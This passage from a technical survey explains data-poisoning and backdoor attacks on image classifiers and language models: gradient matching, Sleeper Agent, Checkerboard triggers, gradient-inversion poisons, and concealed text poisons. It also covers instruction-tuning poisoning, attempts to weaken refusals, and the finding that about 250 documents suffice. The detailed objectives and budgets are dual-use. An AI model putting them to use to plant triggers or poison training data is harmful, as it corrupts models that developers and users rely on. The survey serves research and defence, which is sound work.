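The strongest assumption is that the two gradients stay aligned along the whole training path. The attacker aligns them only at the surrogate's trained weights, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others. The attacker also aligns only the poisons' gradient, but the result concerns the gradient of the entire training set, 99% of which is clean at a 1% budget. Even if the assumption holds, a gradient of zero means only that the adversarial loss has stopped changing, possibly at a value too high for the target to get the wrong label.

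The proposition therefore describes how the attack could work but does not prove that it will. Geiping and colleagues support the assumption with measurements from a ResNet-18. With clean data, the average cosine between the training and adversarial gradients was positive in the first phase of training and then turned negative, so ordinary training made the attacker's label less likely. With poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout. They also point out that the assumption holds exactly if the perturbations have no bound, because the attacker can then turn the poisons into copies of the target, and the gradient of these copies matches the attacker's at every set of weights.

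### Comparison with earlier objectives

Geiping and colleagues compared gradient matching with three earlier attacks on victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% (500 poisons):

| Attack | Six-layer network, $\varepsilon=32$ | ResNet-18, $\varepsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
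| Feature collision (Poison Frogs) | 52.50% | 1.25% |

The figures for Bullseye Polytope and feature collision come from putting their objectives into Geiping and colleagues' procedure, with one surrogate and simulated data augmentation, so the three attacks differed only in their objectives. The result on ResNet-18 is therefore strong evidence that matching features is the wrong goal when a deep victim model learns its features from scratch.

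The comparison with MetaPoison is less well controlled. Geiping and colleagues ran the original MetaPoison code, whose developers had tuned its settings for different limits on image changes and for victims trained without data augmentation, while the victims here used augmentation. MetaPoison also seemed to overfit at $\varepsilon=32$, so its figure for the six-layer network comes from a run at $\varepsilon=16$. Better settings might have narrowed the gap, though deliberate unfairness is unlikely because Geiping and Huang worked on both methods. The standard errors, about 4 percentage points for gradient matching on ResNet-18 and 8 for MetaPoison, are too small to explain the gap.

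A tighter bound makes the attack succeed much less often. On the common benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, with the same budget but $\varepsilon=8$, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded in 45 of 100 trials against a ResNet-18, while feature collision and Convex Polytope succeeded in none. Defence researchers still use gradient matching as a standard test. *SAGE*, for example, found at least 480 of 500 gradient-matching poisons once it had a few verified examples.

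### ImageNet

Gradient matching was the first method to make targeted, clean-label poisons work against modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset. The attacker can download a trained ImageNet network to use as the surrogate instead of training one. With 0.05% of the training images poisoned (about 640) and $\varepsilon=8$, Geiping and colleagues succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 victims. Making a set of poisons took them less than four hours on one graphics card, and they estimate that MetaPoison would have taken more than 500 days.

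The 80% success rate is less precise than the CIFAR-10 figures. Geiping and colleagues trained only one ImageNet victim for each of ten targets, so the rate represents eight successes out of ten, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The surrogate and the victim also had the same architecture, but under a looser bound the attack had a measurable effect on Google's Cloud AutoML, whose architecture the attacker did not know.

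Targeted poisoning on this scale also has a harmless use. A dataset's owner can add poisons that teach a model to give chosen labels to a few secret inputs, then query a suspect model with those inputs to check whether it trained on the data. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi) reports that this reliably identified models trained on the protected data in ImageNet experiments, without reducing their validation accuracy.

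### From one target to a backdoor

Gradient matching is less effective when one set of poisons has several targets. When Geiping and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, their success rate fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and about 36% for four. Poisoning 4% raised the rate for four targets only to 65%, and the rate for 16 targets was 18%. The targets were unrelated images, so their gradients had little in common for the poisons to match.

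A backdoor has to work on many images, but those images share a trigger. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, extended gradient matching to this case. The attacker chooses a small colourful patch, a source class such as dogs and an adversarial label such as "cat". Any dog with the patch should come out as a cat, while ordinary dogs remain dogs. The attacker pastes the patch onto $K$ training images of dogs and replaces $g_{\text{adv}}$ with the average gradient

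$$g_{\text{adv}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_k+p,\,y^{\text{adv}};\theta),$$

where $x_k+p$ is an image with the patch. The poisons are correctly labelled pictures of cats whose gradients match this average. The patch itself never appears in the training data, so nobody can find it by inspecting the images.

With this change alone, the attack succeeded on only 19% of patched test images when the patch was always in the same corner and the images to poison were chosen at random. Souri and colleagues made three improvements.

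They first moved the patch to random positions while computing the poisons. They also chose the images with the largest training gradients to poison, instead of choosing them at random, because an image with a large gradient can change the weights more. Similarly, in the logistic example, examples that the model has not yet fitted have larger factors. Koh and Liang's ambiguous images had worked well for the same reason.

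The third improvement was to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data four times during the 250 updates. Gradient matching normally computes gradients on a surrogate trained without poisons, but the victim's weights adapt to the poisons as it trains. In the logistic example, a single step on the poison shrank its gradient to a fifth of its size. Retraining lets the attacker adjust the poisons for a network already trained on them.

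| Version of the attack (500 poisons, $\varepsilon=16$) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and selected images | 63.49% |
| All three | 85.27% |

These figures are for ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The poisons lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 92.31% to 92.16%. Two earlier clean-label backdoor attacks, one based on feature collision, succeeded less than 4% of the time against the same architecture with the same budget and bound.

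Sleeper Agent's success depends strongly on both the budget and the bound:

| Poisons | Share of CIFAR-10 | Success rate at $\varepsilon=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 24.71% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 49.76% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 72.48% |
| 400 | 0.8% | 81.44% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 85.27% |

At $\varepsilon=8$, 500 poisons succeeded only 37% of the time. Souri and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on almost every patched image for some pairs of classes and very few for others. When the poisoned images came from all ten classes instead of only the adversarial one, the attack worked in 42% of cases at a budget of 1% and 67% at 3%.

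On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned and $\varepsilon=16$, the success rate against ResNet-18 was 44%, compared with 22% without retraining. The poisoned networks were about 2 percentage points less accurate than the clean network, a larger drop than on CIFAR-10.

### A backdoor without optimisation

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a strong clean-label backdoor needs optimised poisons. The attacker makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker, in a chessboard pattern, in a few training images of the adversarial class and leaves their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker adds the same pattern to any image to get the adversarial label. The attacker needs no surrogate and makes the poisons in under 0.1 seconds, while most optimised backdoor attacks take between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds by the paper's measurements.

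They derive the pattern from the idea that a trigger should stand out from the natural variation between images. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels in natural images, they look for the pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,\qquad |\delta_i|\le 1.$$

The result is large when $\delta$ points in a direction in which natural images hardly vary. To avoid having to estimate $\Sigma$ from data, Yang and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. They also apply the same pattern $g$ to all three colour channels, and the quantity to maximise becomes

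$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

with positive constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$. No squared difference can exceed 4, and no $g_i^2$ can exceed 1. A checkerboard of $+1$ and $-1$ reaches both limits everywhere, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are.

This is close to the reasoning behind the implicit gradient. For a linear model fitted by least squares to centred data, $\Sigma$ is proportional to the Hessian, so the clean data barely constrains the weights in directions where the images hardly vary. The second feature in the earlier slope example was an extreme case of this. With Checkerboard, a single poisoned image gave a 74% success rate on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 10. With 20 poisons (0.04% of the training set), the rate was 95.72%.

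However, the formula does not fully explain the result. When Yang and colleagues estimated $\Sigma$ from all the CIFAR-10 training images and let the pattern differ between colour channels, the trigger they computed succeeded only 10% of the time. Restricting that version to brightness raised the rate to 93%, so the evidence for the restriction is mainly experimental.

Under the same conditions, with 20 poisons and a bound of 10, Sleeper Agent succeeded 0.70% of the time. This is unsurprising, because Souri and colleagues, who developed the attack, measured only 25% with 50 poisons and a looser bound. In a separate comparison at 500 poisons, with each attack in its published setting, Yang and colleagues report 100% for Checkerboard and 61.3% for Sleeper Agent, well below the 85% that Souri and colleagues measured. The choice of classes may explain some of the difference, since Yang and colleagues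 used a single pair in their main comparison and Souri and colleagues drew pairs at random.

Several of the other optimised attacks exceeded 90% at 500 poisons, as did an older attack that adds a fixed wave pattern, so Checkerboard's advantage is greatest when the attacker has very few poisons. Checkerboard needed a larger share of the data on harder images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it took 520 poisons, or 40% of the adversarial class, to reach 84% at a bound of 16.

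Sleeper Agent keeps the trigger out of the training data and lets the attacker choose a patch, which could be a sticker on a suitcase. Checkerboard puts its trigger into every poison, and the attacker must later add a pattern that alternates at every pixel across the whole image. Adding this pattern is easy with a digital file but would probably be very difficult with a real object in front of a camera. On CIFAR-10, strong blurring reduced the success of Checkerboard's default trigger almost to zero, although a coarser pattern with more poisons recovered much of it.

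### Turning malicious gradients into images

Gradient matching can also imitate gradients that did not come from any image. In distributed learning, several participants compute gradients on their own data and send them to a central server, so a malicious participant can send any vector. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025) asked whether an attacker who can submit only training examples could do as much damage. Their attacker searches for images and labels that would produce a gradient close to a known malicious one.

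They tried three malicious gradients, all meant to lower accuracy. Let $g^a$ be the average gradient on the attacker's clean data, $g^p$ the average gradient on the poisons, and $g^{a\cup p}$ the average gradient on both sets combined.

| Gradient attack | What the poisons minimise | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Ascent | $\cos(g^{a\cup p},\,g^a)$ | Training moves backwards |
| Orthogonal Gradient | $\cos^2(g^{a\cup p},\,g^a)$ | Training stalls |
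| Little is Enough | $\lVert g^p-(g^a-z\sigma)\rVert^2$ | Training drifts off course |

In the last row, $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each component of the clean gradients, and the attacker chooses $z$ to do the most damage while keeping the poisoned gradient close enough to the clean ones to pass filters that discard outliers. The first row resembles what *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) had predicted for accuracy-degrading attacks, where poisons would have large gradients that point opposite to the clean ones.

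Bouaziz and colleagues tested the attacks on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. When poisons made up 1% of every batch, Little is Enough reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing in three of four runs, although every poison was a valid image. This was a far larger drop than the 14 percentage points that exact metagradients achieved with a 2.5% budget. The other two attacks slowed training only slightly at 1%.

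The 1% budget is not comparable with those of other attacks, because this attacker sees the victim's current weights and makes new poisons at every training step. Over the planned 50 epochs, the attacker would make about half as many different poisons as there are clean images. The attacker can also adapt the poisons to each change in the weights, whereas an ordinary poisoner has to choose the images before training starts. This may be why the result does not conflict with the minimum budgets that Lu and colleagues derived for reaching a chosen set of bad weights.

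The damage also depended on the victim's optimiser, and the breakdown occurred with plain stochastic gradient descent. With Adam, which rescales each update, poisons at 1% reduced the network's best validation accuracy only from 67.1% to about 66.3%. At 20%, the best accuracy was still above 61%, but the network took between 17 and 34 epochs to reach it instead of four. Malicious gradients sent directly, rather than produced by poisoned images, reduced accuracy to about 10% under both optimisers, even at 1%. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values, far fewer than a typical network has weights, so images can produce only some of the gradients that an attacker might want.

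Tighter limits on the images weakened the attack further. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting a worst case and leave open whether the attack would work if the attacker had to estimate the victim's weights with a surrogate model.

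## Optimising text to poison language models

Most of the attacks described so far adjust pixel values by small amounts, which is not possible with text. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and converts each token into a vector called an embedding. The attacker can compute a gradient, which describes how the adversarial loss would respond to a small change in an embedding, but the changed vector would almost never be the embedding of another token. The attacker therefore has to use the gradient to choose between whole tokens, even though replacing a token is a large change and the gradient is only accurate for small ones.

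The perturbation bound has no obvious equivalent in text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have instead restricted which words a poison may contain, or required its label to be correct.

Language models also take much longer to train than the image classifiers in earlier experiments. Most attackers couldn't afford to pretrain a large one even once, so they have to use smaller surrogates, short stretches of training or a single trained model. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note that many poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test poisons on it.

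An attacker who targets an image classifier wants a particular label, but one who targets a language model may want anything from a specific word to an insulting tone. As *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) points out, a model that answers open-ended questions has no ground-truth labels to flip. To optimise for a behaviour, the attacker needs a differentiable measure of it, usually the probability that the model gives to sample texts that show the behaviour. Human readers, another model or a keyword search must separately check whether the model behaves that way when it writes freely.

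### Choosing words by gradient

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, adapted MetaPoison's approach to text. Their attacker chooses a trigger phrase, such as a film title, and aims to change how a model treats any text that contains it. Ordinary users will type the phrase themselves, so the attacker never has to alter an input at test time. The simplest poisons would contain the phrase, and a victim who noticed the problem could find them with a text search. Wallace and colleagues therefore required that the poisons share no token with the phrase.

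The attacker starts from sentences that do contain the phrase and replaces tokens one at a time until none of the phrase is left. To choose a replacement, they take one training step on a surrogate with the poison in the batch, measure the adversarial loss afterwards and differentiate it with respect to the embedding $e_i$ of the token at position $i$. If $g_i$ is this gradient, a new token with embedding $e'$ should change the loss by about

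$$(e'-e_i)^\top g_i.$$

Suppose embeddings had only two components, the current token's embedding was $(0.5,\,0.5)$ and the gradient was $(2,-1)$. The formula predicts that a token at $(-1,0)$ would change the loss by −2.5 and a token at $(0,1)$ by −1.5. The first prediction is less reliable because that token is more than twice as far from the current one. The attacker therefore uses the formula only to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, then recomputes the loss with each of them and keeps the best. For a text of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the shortlist reduces the number of replacements to test from a million to 1,000.

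Like MetaPoison, the attack averages the gradient over several surrogates at different stages of training, and it also averages over different random batches. Wallace and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

| Attacker's goal | Clean training examples | Success with concealed poisons | Success with poisons that contain the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify negative reviews of a film as positive | 67,439 | 49% with 50 poisons | 100% with 50 poisons |
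| Write negative text about a phone | About 50,000 | Nearly 20% with 150 poisons | Effect begins at about 50 poisons |
| Mistranslate one drink as another | 160,239 | Over 40% with 150 poisons | 100% with more than 30 poisons |

The review classifier's accuracy on other text fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Its 50 poisons made up about 0.07% of the training set, or about 0.7% counting only whole sentences, since most of the set consisted of fragments of the same 6,920 sentences. For translation, Wallace and colleagues relaxed the rule by letting the poisons contain the general word for the drink, and they repeated some poisons to reach 150.

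The optimised poisons were weaker than the sentences they had started from. Optimisation only helped the attacker conceal the poisons, and did so imperfectly, because they often contained phrases that were not fluent English.

Feature collision cannot fully explain how the poisons worked. Wallace and colleagues found that, before the poisoned training, many of the poisons were further than ordinary training examples from the test sentences containing the phrase in the model's feature space.

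### Picking strong examples for instruction tuning

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked much larger models, with up to 11 billion weights. In instruction tuning, a developer fine-tunes a language model on many tasks phrased as instructions, often using examples that outsiders have submitted. Wan and colleagues thought methods like MetaPoison would need far too much computation at this size, so their attacker computes no gradients through the language model. The attacker takes texts from existing datasets, replaces names in them with the trigger phrase, and picks poisons from the results.

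The rule for picking them comes from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases. Let $w_T$ be its weight for the trigger phrase, $x_T$ the number of times the phrase appears in a text, and $p$ the probability that the classifier gives to the label "positive". If the text's label is "positive", the gradient of its loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_T}=-x_T\,(1-p).$$

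A text that mentions the phrase once and has a 90% predicted probability of being positive has a gradient of size 0.1, while one that mentions it twice and has a 20% probability has a gradient of size 1.6. The best poisons are therefore texts that repeat the phrase and are labelled positive but that the model classifies as negative. Wan and colleagues estimate the probability of a positive label, $p$, with a surrogate language model. They rescale the phrase count and $p$ to run from 0 to 1, then rank the texts by the rescaled count minus the rescaled $p$.

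They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, then tested them on 13 other classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech. The attack succeeded when the model classified a negative text containing the phrase as positive. With 100 poisons, about 2% of the data, the success rate was 92.8% if the poisons had wrong labels and 55.6% if their labels were correct. With correctly labelled poisons, the success rate rose to 71.6% for 200 examples and 77.6% for 400.

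It is less clear how much the selection rule contributed. With 100 mislabelled poisons, the rule did better than random selection on toxicity tasks (70.7% to 37.7%) but worse on sentiment tasks (69.2% to 83.8%). Both of the rule's rates are well below 92.8%, so this comparison presumably used a different model or training run. Wan and colleagues preferred the rule because its effect spread to a wider range of tasks.

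A second attack was meant to make the model fail at any task whose input mentioned the phrase. Poisons with the phrase itself as the output lowered scores by an average of 39.3 points, against 20.0 for poisons with a random token as the output. The attack was also stronger when the poisons were spread over more training tasks. With 756 poisons in only two tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the phrase appeared, hardly more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by between 42.9 and 46.0 points.

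### Teaching a response that is not in the data

Both of these attacks mostly targeted fine-tuning. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) applied gradient matching to pretraining. Like *Data Taggants*, the method is meant to help a dataset's owner detect unauthorised training. The owner makes up a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a short, random secret response, and wants models trained on the dataset to associate the two. To do this, the owner adds texts that teach the association without containing the pair. Adding the pair itself would also work, but a developer could block the model from repeating its training data word for word. An attacker could use the same method to teach a model something harmful.

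Write $x^s$ and $y^s$ for the secret prompt and response, and $x_p$ for a poison. The owner solves

$$\max_{x_p}\ \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(y^s\mid x^s)\big],\ \nabla_\theta\big[-\log p_\theta(x_p)\big]\Big).$$

This is the gradient-matching objective for a single poison, with the secret response in place of the mislabelled target image.

Each position in the poison holds a probability for each token in the vocabulary, as in Infusion's attack on text, and the model receives the average of the token embeddings weighted by these probabilities. Gumbel-softmax adds random noise that imitates the choice of a single token while keeping the calculation differentiable. After 200 updates, the owner draws actual tokens from the probabilities.

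Bouaziz and colleagues computed the poisons on surrogates that they had pretrained on at least 20 billion tokens. The victims had between 135 million and 1.4 billion weights and trained from new random weights on 5 or 10 billion tokens. The main comparison used a model with 360 million weights and four secrets, with 32 poisons of 512 tokens for each secret. Copies of these poisons made up 0.003% of the training tokens, or about 150,000 out of 5 billion, so each poison must have appeared at least twice on average. Other parts of *Winter Soldier* give 64 or 128 poisons of different lengths, so the share of tokens is a better measure of the amount of poison than the count.

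Bouaziz and colleagues used a much weaker measure of success than most attacks do. They checked whether each token of the response was among the model's most likely next tokens (up to the top 20), given the correct earlier tokens. The chance of finding a random token in the top 20 is 0.04%, so four hits out of four would happen by chance about three times in $10^{14}$. The reported p-values were as low as $10^{-14}$ for the 360-million-weight model and $10^{-55}$ for the largest model, which had 20 response tokens to predict. These are overwhelming evidence that the models learned something from the poisons, but they don't show that the models would usually write the response, since a token in twentieth place can still be very unlikely.

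The full pair of secret prompt and response never appears in the data, but the one poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats several words from the end of the secret sequence. Still, the poisons did more than put the right tokens together, since random texts that paired each prompt token with a response token gave p-values of $10^{-4}$ at best.

As in Wallace and colleagues' experiments, the direct method worked best, which here meant adding the secret pair itself. The optimised poisons were also easy to recognise as junk, and a publicly available quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues leave open whether the association would survive the further training that usually follows pretraining.

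### Training a generator with metagradients

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, avoid the problem of discrete tokens by not differentiating with respect to the text. They give each training text a weight that multiplies its loss, and use Engstrom and colleagues' method to compute the metagradient with respect to these weights. This gives each text a score for how much training on it helped. A second language model, the generator, then learns to write texts that score well. The method can produce training data for other purposes besides poisoning.

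It works as follows:

1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model with a billion weights, paraphrases a batch of Wikipedia articles several times each.
2. A fresh copy of the model to be influenced, called the target model, trains on the paraphrases with every weight $w_i$ set to 1.
3. The researcher measures a differentiable quantity $\Phi$ on the trained model and works back through the training to find $r_i=\partial\Phi/\partial w_i$ for each text.
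4. The generator receives $r_i$ as its reward for text $i$. Reinforcement learning compares each paraphrase with others and makes the generator more likely to write those with higher rewards.
5. The researcher discards the trained target model and starts again with new paraphrases.

Using $\Phi$ itself as the reward would be simpler, but it failed in Thrush and colleagues' tests. It gives one score for a whole training run and doesn't show which texts were responsible for it.

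The reward $r_i$ measures the effect of giving an existing text slightly more weight, whereas updating the generator changes which texts it writes. Thrush and colleagues prove that the two lead to nearly the same update under certain conditions. If the target model trains for $T$ steps with step size $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the error is of order

$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2}+\sqrt{\eta T}.$$

It is therefore small when batches are large and training is short and gentle. However, the proof assumes a convex loss and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the successful experiments used a different optimiser.

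### From QR codes to Spanish stories

Thrush and colleagues chose strange goals to test how precise the control could be. In the first demonstration, they wanted 441 weights in GPT-2's last layer to form a QR code of 21 by 21 pixels. Each weight had to go up or down during training, depending on the colour of its pixel. After 200 updates to the generator, training GPT-2 on the paraphrases produced a scannable code. They ran this experiment only once because of its cost.

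A second, smaller experiment drew the number 67 in 42 of the weights. Only one combination of settings produced a perfect image, and only on a second run with different articles. The paraphrases remained coherent, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect they encoded a picture. In the third demonstration, the goal was to reduce the overall size of the last layer's weights. The weights shrank slightly, but the sample texts from one of these generators degenerated into gibberish.

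The other two demonstrations used Llama 3.2 as the target model and gave the generator goals that a person could recognise in its texts. In one, the goal was a low loss on stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learned to write in the chosen language, although the articles it was given were in English and its instructions never mentioned translation. In the other, the goal was a low loss on a 32-character identifier, and the generator learned to write the identifier.

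None of these experiments shows that a small number of poisoned texts is enough. The target model trained only on generated texts, and the QR code experiment used 98,304 of them for each update to the generator. Thrush and colleagues did not test whether a few generated texts would still have an effect when mixed into a large amount of clean data, as a poisoner would need them to.

### The choice of optimiser

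The results depended heavily on the optimiser used to train the target model. Thrush and colleagues compared SGD with Adam, which is much more common for language models. The generators reached their goals reliably only when their rewards came from training with Adam, even when the metagradient covered a single training step.

With one step of SGD, the reward for text $i$ is, up to a constant,

$$r_i=-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Phi^\top\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i,$$

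where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that text. This is also a common shortcut for influence functions, with the inverse Hessian left out. Adam divides the update to each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. The same text can therefore have a large effect on one weight and a small effect on another, even if its gradient is equally large for both.

Computing the metagradient through more training steps also helped. The perfect image of 67 came from a metagradient through 96 steps of Adam, and generators trained on metagradients through 8 steps or one step did worse on the same test.

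In most of these experiments, the final test used the same optimiser as the rewards, so a mismatch cannot explain why SGD failed. In one further test, Thrush and colleagues used Adam even for the generator that had learned from SGD. They trained Llama 3.2 on 10 million tokens from each generator and measured its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly. On Spanish stories, perplexity fell from 204 to 54 with the generator that had learned from SGD, and to 31 with the one that had learned from Adam. The SGD rewards therefore contained some useful information, although that generator never switched to Spanish. These results imply that poisoners should compute poisons with the optimiser their victim is likely to use. Bouaziz and colleagues' earlier attack with malicious gradients also depended on whether the victim used Adam.

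### Rewriting examples instead of reweighting them

Infusion, which used influence functions to choose and edit training texts, had only weak effects on language models. The cause could be the choice of examples or the edits. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two possibilities by using one method to choose examples and several to edit them.

They fine-tuned four models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters on 64,000 pairs of instructions and responses. They studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each model, they used influence functions to find the 1,600 examples (2.5%) that should strengthen abstention most ("helpful") and the 1,600 that should weaken it most ("harmful"). They then retrained the model after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight in the loss, or replacing its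 responses with ones that either declined to answer or expressed willingness to comply. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen examples.

Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the one that the influence scores predicted. Changing the weight or the number of examples did not help. Rewriting the responses moved the behaviour in the intended direction, and the effect generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on responses that declined to answer:

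| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The influence scores were therefore useful for finding examples to rewrite, although they poorly predicted the effect of reweighting the originals. Reweighting an example changes only the length of its gradient, while a new response can also change its direction. When Luo and colleagues recomputed the scores with the new responses, the scores of many harmful examples changed sign. This suggests that a poison's strength comes mainly from what the model learns from its text, and that careful placement can add to it.

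Choosing examples by influence helped less consistently when they repeated the experiment on refusals of harmful requests. They rewrote responses to encourage compliance and tested OLMo2-7B on several sets of harmful prompts. On one set, the safety score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 with random examples and to 0.42 with examples chosen by influence. On another, it fell from 0.79 to 0.35 and 0.33 respectively, so the choice of examples made almost no difference.

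Luo and colleagues were studying how training data shapes behaviour. Their rewritten examples would be easy to spot as poisons because the responses came from fixed sets of templates and often ignored the question. An attacker would also have to alter 1,600 specific examples in someone else's dataset.

### Poisons that a language model writes

An attacker can also get effective text without computing gradients. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the poisons, used a second model to rate how natural they sounded, and kept the best of up to three attempts. The poisons were meant to make a model mention a chosen thing, such as a particular country or year, whenever it performed one kind of task, such as writing a poem.

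Sun and colleagues added 10 of these poisons to 1,000 clean fine-tuning examples and tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion weights. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, mentioned the chosen thing in more than 70% of their outputs for the poisoned task. The average across all models and all 16 configurations was 38.8%. Poisons that mentioned the thing five times were about twice as successful as poisons that mentioned it once.

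Sun and colleagues did not compare their poisons with optimised ones, so using gradients might have improved them. But their results set a high standard for optimised text to beat. So do those of the study that found that the number of poisons needed was nearly constant across model sizes, which also used unoptimised documents.

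## How many poisons an attack needs

An attack might need a fixed share of the training data, a fixed number of poisons regardless of how much clean data there is, or a number that depends mostly on the target. In the earlier slope example, lowering a slope that the clean data supported took a third of the training set at every size. Setting the weight of a feature that the clean data never used took only one poison, however many clean examples there were.

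### Counts for optimised attacks

Published counts for optimised attacks run from one poison to about a thousand, under very different conditions:

| Attack | What the victim trains | Poisons | Constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chosen prediction** | | | | **Success rate** |
| Koh and Liang's influence attack | Last layer | 1 (0.06%) | Changes vanish when pixels are rounded | 57% |
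| Feature collision | Last layer | 1 (0.06%) | Penalty on visible change | 100% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer, extractor unknown to the attacker | 5 (1%) | $\varepsilon=25.5$ | 42.5% |
| MetaPoison | All layers, fine-tuning | About 25 (0.05%) | No watermark | 100% |
| Feature collision | All layers, fine-tuning | 50 (0.1%) | Watermark at 30% opacity | About 60% |
| MetaPoison | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 (1%) | $\varepsilon=8$ plus a colour shift | 40–90% |
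| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 (1%) | $\varepsilon=16$ | 90% |
| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 (1%) | $\varepsilon=8$ | 45% |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet from scratch | About 640 (0.05%) | $\varepsilon=8$ | 80% |
| **Backdoor** | | | | **Success rate** |
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 50 (0.1%) | $\varepsilon=16$ | 25% |
| Sleeper Agent | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 500 (1%) | $\varepsilon=16$ | 85% |
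| Wallace and colleagues' concealed text | Review classifier | 50 (0.07%) | No token shared with the trigger phrase | 49% |
| **Lower accuracy** | | | | **Fall in accuracy** |
| Metagradients | CIFAR-10 from scratch | 1,000 (2.5%) | Any valid image, any label | 14 points |
| Gradient Cancelling | CIFAR-10 from scratch | About 1,050 (3% of the clean number) | Apparently no limit on pixel values | 13.7 points |

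Researchers chose most of these counts in advance, often as a round percentage, so they are not minimums. For example, MetaPoison occasionally worked with a single poison on a network trained from scratch.

The number of poisons an attack needs depends largely on how much of the network the victim trains. One poison can be enough when the victim trains only the last layer. Attacks on fully fine-tuned networks used 25 to 50 poisons, and most attacks on networks trained from scratch used hundreds.

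The perturbation bound can matter as much as the number of poisons. For Sleeper Agent, reducing the bound from 16 to 8 lowered the success rate about as much as removing more than 400 of the 500 poisons.

The two gradient-matching results at $\varepsilon=8$ are evidence that an attack doesn't need to poison a fixed share of the training set. ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, but the attack on it used only 1.3 times as many poisons and succeeded more often. A 1% budget on ImageNet would have been about 12,800 images. This is only one comparison, though, and the ImageNet success rate comes from ten trials. ImageNet images are also larger, so the attacker can adjust more pixels in each poison.

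### 250 documents at every model size

The largest experiments on this question used language models and unoptimised poisons. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each, for a total of 72 training runs.

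The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger string. Each poison consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

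With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The average poison was 1,680 tokens long, so the poisoned share of the largest model's data was

$$\frac{250\times1{,}680}{260\ \text{billion}}=\frac{420{,}000}{260\ \text{billion}}\approx0.00016\%.$$

Poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. If the attack had needed the same share at every model size, poisoning the 13-billion-weight model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

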